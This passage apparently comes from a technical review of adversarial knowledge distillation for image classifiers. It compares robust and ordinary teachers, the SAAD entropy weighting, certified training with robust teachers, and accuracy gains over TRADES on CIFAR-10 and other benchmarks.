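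It is also unclear whether the teacher's uncertainty matters specifically on the unlearnable images, since a teacher that is uncertain about them may be uncertain about everything. In an earlier paper, Lee and Chung mixed correct labels into the outputs of Rebuffi's teacher for all images. The more they mixed in, the more the student overfitted. This is good evidence that confidence causes harm, but it doesn't show which images the harm comes from. A better test would compare softening a confident teacher's outputs on only the unlearnable images with softening them on an equal number of learnable ones.

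### Giving confident answers less weight

Someone who has only a confident teacher can reduce its influence image by image. The earlier paper, *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, published in December 2025, proposes a method called SAAD. It multiplies the distillation loss for each image by the teacher's entropy on the student's adversarial example:

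$$\mathcal{L}_{SAAD}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}H\big(p(x_i')\big)\,\mathcal{L}_{AD}(x_i)$$

An image on which the teacher's entropy is 1.5 counts 30 times as much as one on which it is 0.05. The original reason for this weighting was that perturbations can transfer between networks. When a perturbation made on the student also affects the teacher, the teacher becomes less certain, so high entropy marks the images on which the two networks share a weakness. Training on only 4,839 of these images gave 44.00% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 44.42% from training on all 50,000 images.

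The underlying loss comes from IGDM, a method that also passes on information about the teacher's gradients. These are the results for ResNet-18 students on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack:

| Training | Bartoldson's teacher | Gowal's teacher |
|---|---|---|
| ARD | 41.66% | 40.79% |
| IGDM | 44.94% | 44.76% |
| SAAD | 50.34% | 50.35% |

The weighting turned two harmful teachers into helpful ones. For the student of Gowal's teacher, it also raised accuracy from 52.01% to 58.61% under Square, an attack that uses no gradients, so hidden gradients can't explain the gain. On CIFAR-100, robust accuracy rose from 24.81% with IGDM to 27.58%, and on Tiny-ImageNet from 22.52% to 23.42%.

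A well-chosen teacher is still better than a corrected one. With the larger version of Chen's teacher, IGDM reached 52.55% without the weighting, and SAAD reached 52.69%. The variant SAAD-C uses the confident answers only for clean images. With Gowal's teacher, it raised clean accuracy from 83.69% to 86.39% and lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.63 points, a better trade-off than Takahashi and colleagues got from their balanced ordinary teacher.

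### Robust teachers in certified training

Certified accuracy offers a further check on robust teachers. Certified training calculates limits on how far a network's outputs can move under any perturbation within the budget, and trains the network to keep them small. The resulting guarantees usually cost a lot of clean accuracy. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, adds a teacher's activations to this kind of training, using the distance

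$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\|h(x')-h^t(x)\|_2^2$$

where h gives the student's activations and hᵗ the teacher's. Apart from the square, this is the distance that Cao and colleagues use for attacked images, taken over the worst perturbation instead of one found by an attack. But De Palma uses adversarially trained teachers, and reports that their robustness is essential to the method's success. The students had better combinations of clean and certified accuracy than certified training alone produced, and much higher certified robustness than their teachers.

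Melis and colleagues also found that a robust teacher improves certified training. Matching the teacher's outputs gave up to 5.40 points more certified accuracy than matching its activations, so the benefit does not seem to require copying the teacher's internal features.

### Gains over adversarial training alone

These papers share TRADES as a baseline, so their methods can be compared. The table shows how many points each method gained or lost relative to the TRADES result in the same paper, for ResNet-18 students on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

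| Method | Teacher | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla feature distillation | Ordinary | +6.4 | +1.2 | not reported |
| B-MTARD | Ordinary and robust | +6.0 | −2.4 | −4.6 |
| Joint information-bottleneck version | Ordinary and robust | +0.5 | +1.4 | +2.1 |
| One-teacher information-bottleneck version | Robust | +0.1 | +1.4 | +2.0 |
| ARD | Robust, confident (Bartoldson) | +1.9 | −4.3 | −4.8 |
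| SAAD | Robust, confident (Bartoldson) | +1.6 | +4.6 | +3.9 |
| IGDM | Robust, uncertain (larger Chen) | +2.6 | +8.5 | +6.1 |

The TRADES baseline had 49.75% accuracy under AutoAttack in Takahashi and colleagues' experiments and 46.46% in the SAAD experiments, so differences of a few points between papers mean little. Within each paper, the results are fairly consistent. An ordinary teacher mainly raises clean accuracy. A robust teacher can raise robust accuracy by several points if it is uncertain on the right images or if training gives less weight to its confident predictions, but otherwise it can do harm. Using a robust teacher also requires training it first, and in these experiments it was usually a much larger network than the student.

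None of these gains measures which features the student acquired. B-MTARD and vanilla feature distillation raise clean accuracy by about the same amount, which could be consistent with either transferred non-robust features or less overfitting to adversarial examples. For robust teachers, the best-supported explanation hardly involves transfer. In Lee and Chung's model, the student learns the robust feature u from either teacher, and the good teacher helps by favoring no class on images that the student cannot learn.
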